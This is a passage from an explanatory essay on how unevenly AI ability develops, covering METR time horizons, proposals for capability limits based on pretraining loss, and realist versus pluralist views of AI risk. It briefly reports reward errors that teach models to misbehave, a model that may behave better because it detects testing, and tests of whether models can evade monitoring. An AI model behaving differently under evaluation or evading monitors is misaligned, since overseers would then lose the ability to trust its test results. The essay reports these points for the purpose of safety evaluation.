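| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
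| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not estimated |

Models have improved a lot since July 2025, so the horizons are out of date, but the table shows how much the rate of progress can matter. A skill with a horizon 50 times shorter than another's will reach the other's present level in just under two years if its horizon doubles every four months, but will take more than nine years if it doubles every 20 months.

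The estimates are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no proper records of how long people take, and few covered subjects outside those AI is good at. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks hardly test. How fast AI automates a whole field may depend on the last few skills it learns, and a trend line fitted to its best skills is little help in predicting those.

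For some skills, the length of a task isn't a good guide to its difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long, and still answered 67% correctly when the videos lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

Ability is uneven within software too. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. A person who needed a two-hour job done couldn't tell from the horizon alone which group the job was in.

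Equal steps along the line may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

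These problems get worse the further a forecaster extends the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers what would happen if the horizon doubled every month after Mythos Preview, a scenario it calls unlikely but worth examining. Seven doublings from 87 hours would give 11,136 hours, or over five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. Even the starting point was uncertain, because by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

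### A speed limit based on one number

The choice of measure could soon affect what AI companies are allowed to build. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that they adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Pretraining loss is attractive because it reflects ability in many subjects and companies can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

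Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains these drawbacks in detail.

A limit on loss has three problems. First, loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, so a strict enough limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Second, companies could make their models' loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing the last part of pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. Third, companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to behave badly.

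Kaplan's evidence for the third point comes from four Claude models that went through later training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that better pretraining makes models easier to align. But four models is a very small sample, and the largest was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. 机器之心 notes that Kaplan regards the evidence as preliminary.

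Kaplan tracks ability after training with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and the company's best unreleased model scores 186.3. The index includes the effects of reinforcement learning, but because it is a single number, a model could become much better at hacking without its score rising much. Kaplan therefore proposes using several measures. Loss would serve as an early warning, the index would track overall ability, and others would test whether models can evade monitoring and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

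Lawmakers have a similar problem with computing power. In both California and New York, strict safety rules begin to apply at 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable AI models in the world, used less than that.

### Why failure at one task is poor evidence of safety

Unevenness can also make AI more dangerous, because people may infer from a system's obvious weaknesses that it is harmless. This inference is often right about humans, since someone who regularly loses at tic-tac-toe probably can't break into a bank's computers. But Reed points out that AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe.

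In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call a mind "familiar" if it thinks like ours and "strange" if it doesn't. Because AI's design and training are so different from ours, they expect it to remain strange, with superhuman abilities in some areas and surprising failures in others.

One of their examples is software that recognises objects in pictures. Researchers can make it give an absurd answer, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, by changing a picture in ways that people can't see. Critics conclude that the software never understood the pictures, but experiments have found that it was responding consistently to real features that people don't notice. People make strange mistakes too, as optical illusions show, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack intelligence.

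Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to an AI's successes. A high IQ score may be a sign of broader ability in a person, but it doesn't justify the same conclusion about an AI.

AI ability can be uneven even though benchmark scores are strongly correlated, meaning that models that are bad at one thing tend to be bad at others. These correlations compare AI models with one another, not with people. Imagine three models that score 5, 10 and 15 on simple puzzles and 85, 90 and 95 on hacking, where a skilled person would score 50 on each. The correlation is perfect, yet all three models are much worse than the person at puzzles and much better at hacking. The model with the lowest puzzle score is also the weakest hacker of the three, but it still hacks far better than the person.

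If AI ability is uneven, people also may not get a warning they are counting on. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. An AI could have every ability it needs to do great harm and still make mistakes that a child wouldn't.

METR's results suggest a further danger. If AI is better at making models more capable than at designing useful tests of them, automated research could speed up AI development more than it speeds up safety testing. The results cover only one kind of safety work, though, and AI may help more with other kinds.

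### Two views of intelligence, two views of risk

People who agree about what AI can do today may still disagree about the risk because they have different ideas of intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues trace this disagreement through safety research and regulation.

Realists, who regard intelligence as a single capacity, see progress in one area as a sign that AI is moving up a general scale. They expect that a system high enough on that scale will pursue its goals in every area of life. They also tend to look for general solutions, such as methods that keep working as systems become more capable. They favour regulation based on a system's capability, regardless of its use.

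Pluralists, who see intelligence as many separate capacities, expect different dangers in different settings. They want separate safety measures for medicine, driving and education, and rules that depend on how people use a system. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example, although the Act also has rules for general-purpose models.

A regulator who looks only at overall ability may overlook a model that has an average score but a superhuman talent for designing viruses. If the regulator instead looks only at each use separately, they may overlook a model that is safe as a tutor and as a programming assistant but can combine persuasion and hacking when it acts by itself.

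Oldenburg and colleagues also raise a problem for pluralists. If AI and human abilities have no common measure, it's hard to see how anyone could tell whether a machine is becoming dangerous. But safety testers can measure harm without measuring intelligence. In the biological weapons tests, they only have to compare how many novices succeed with and without the model.
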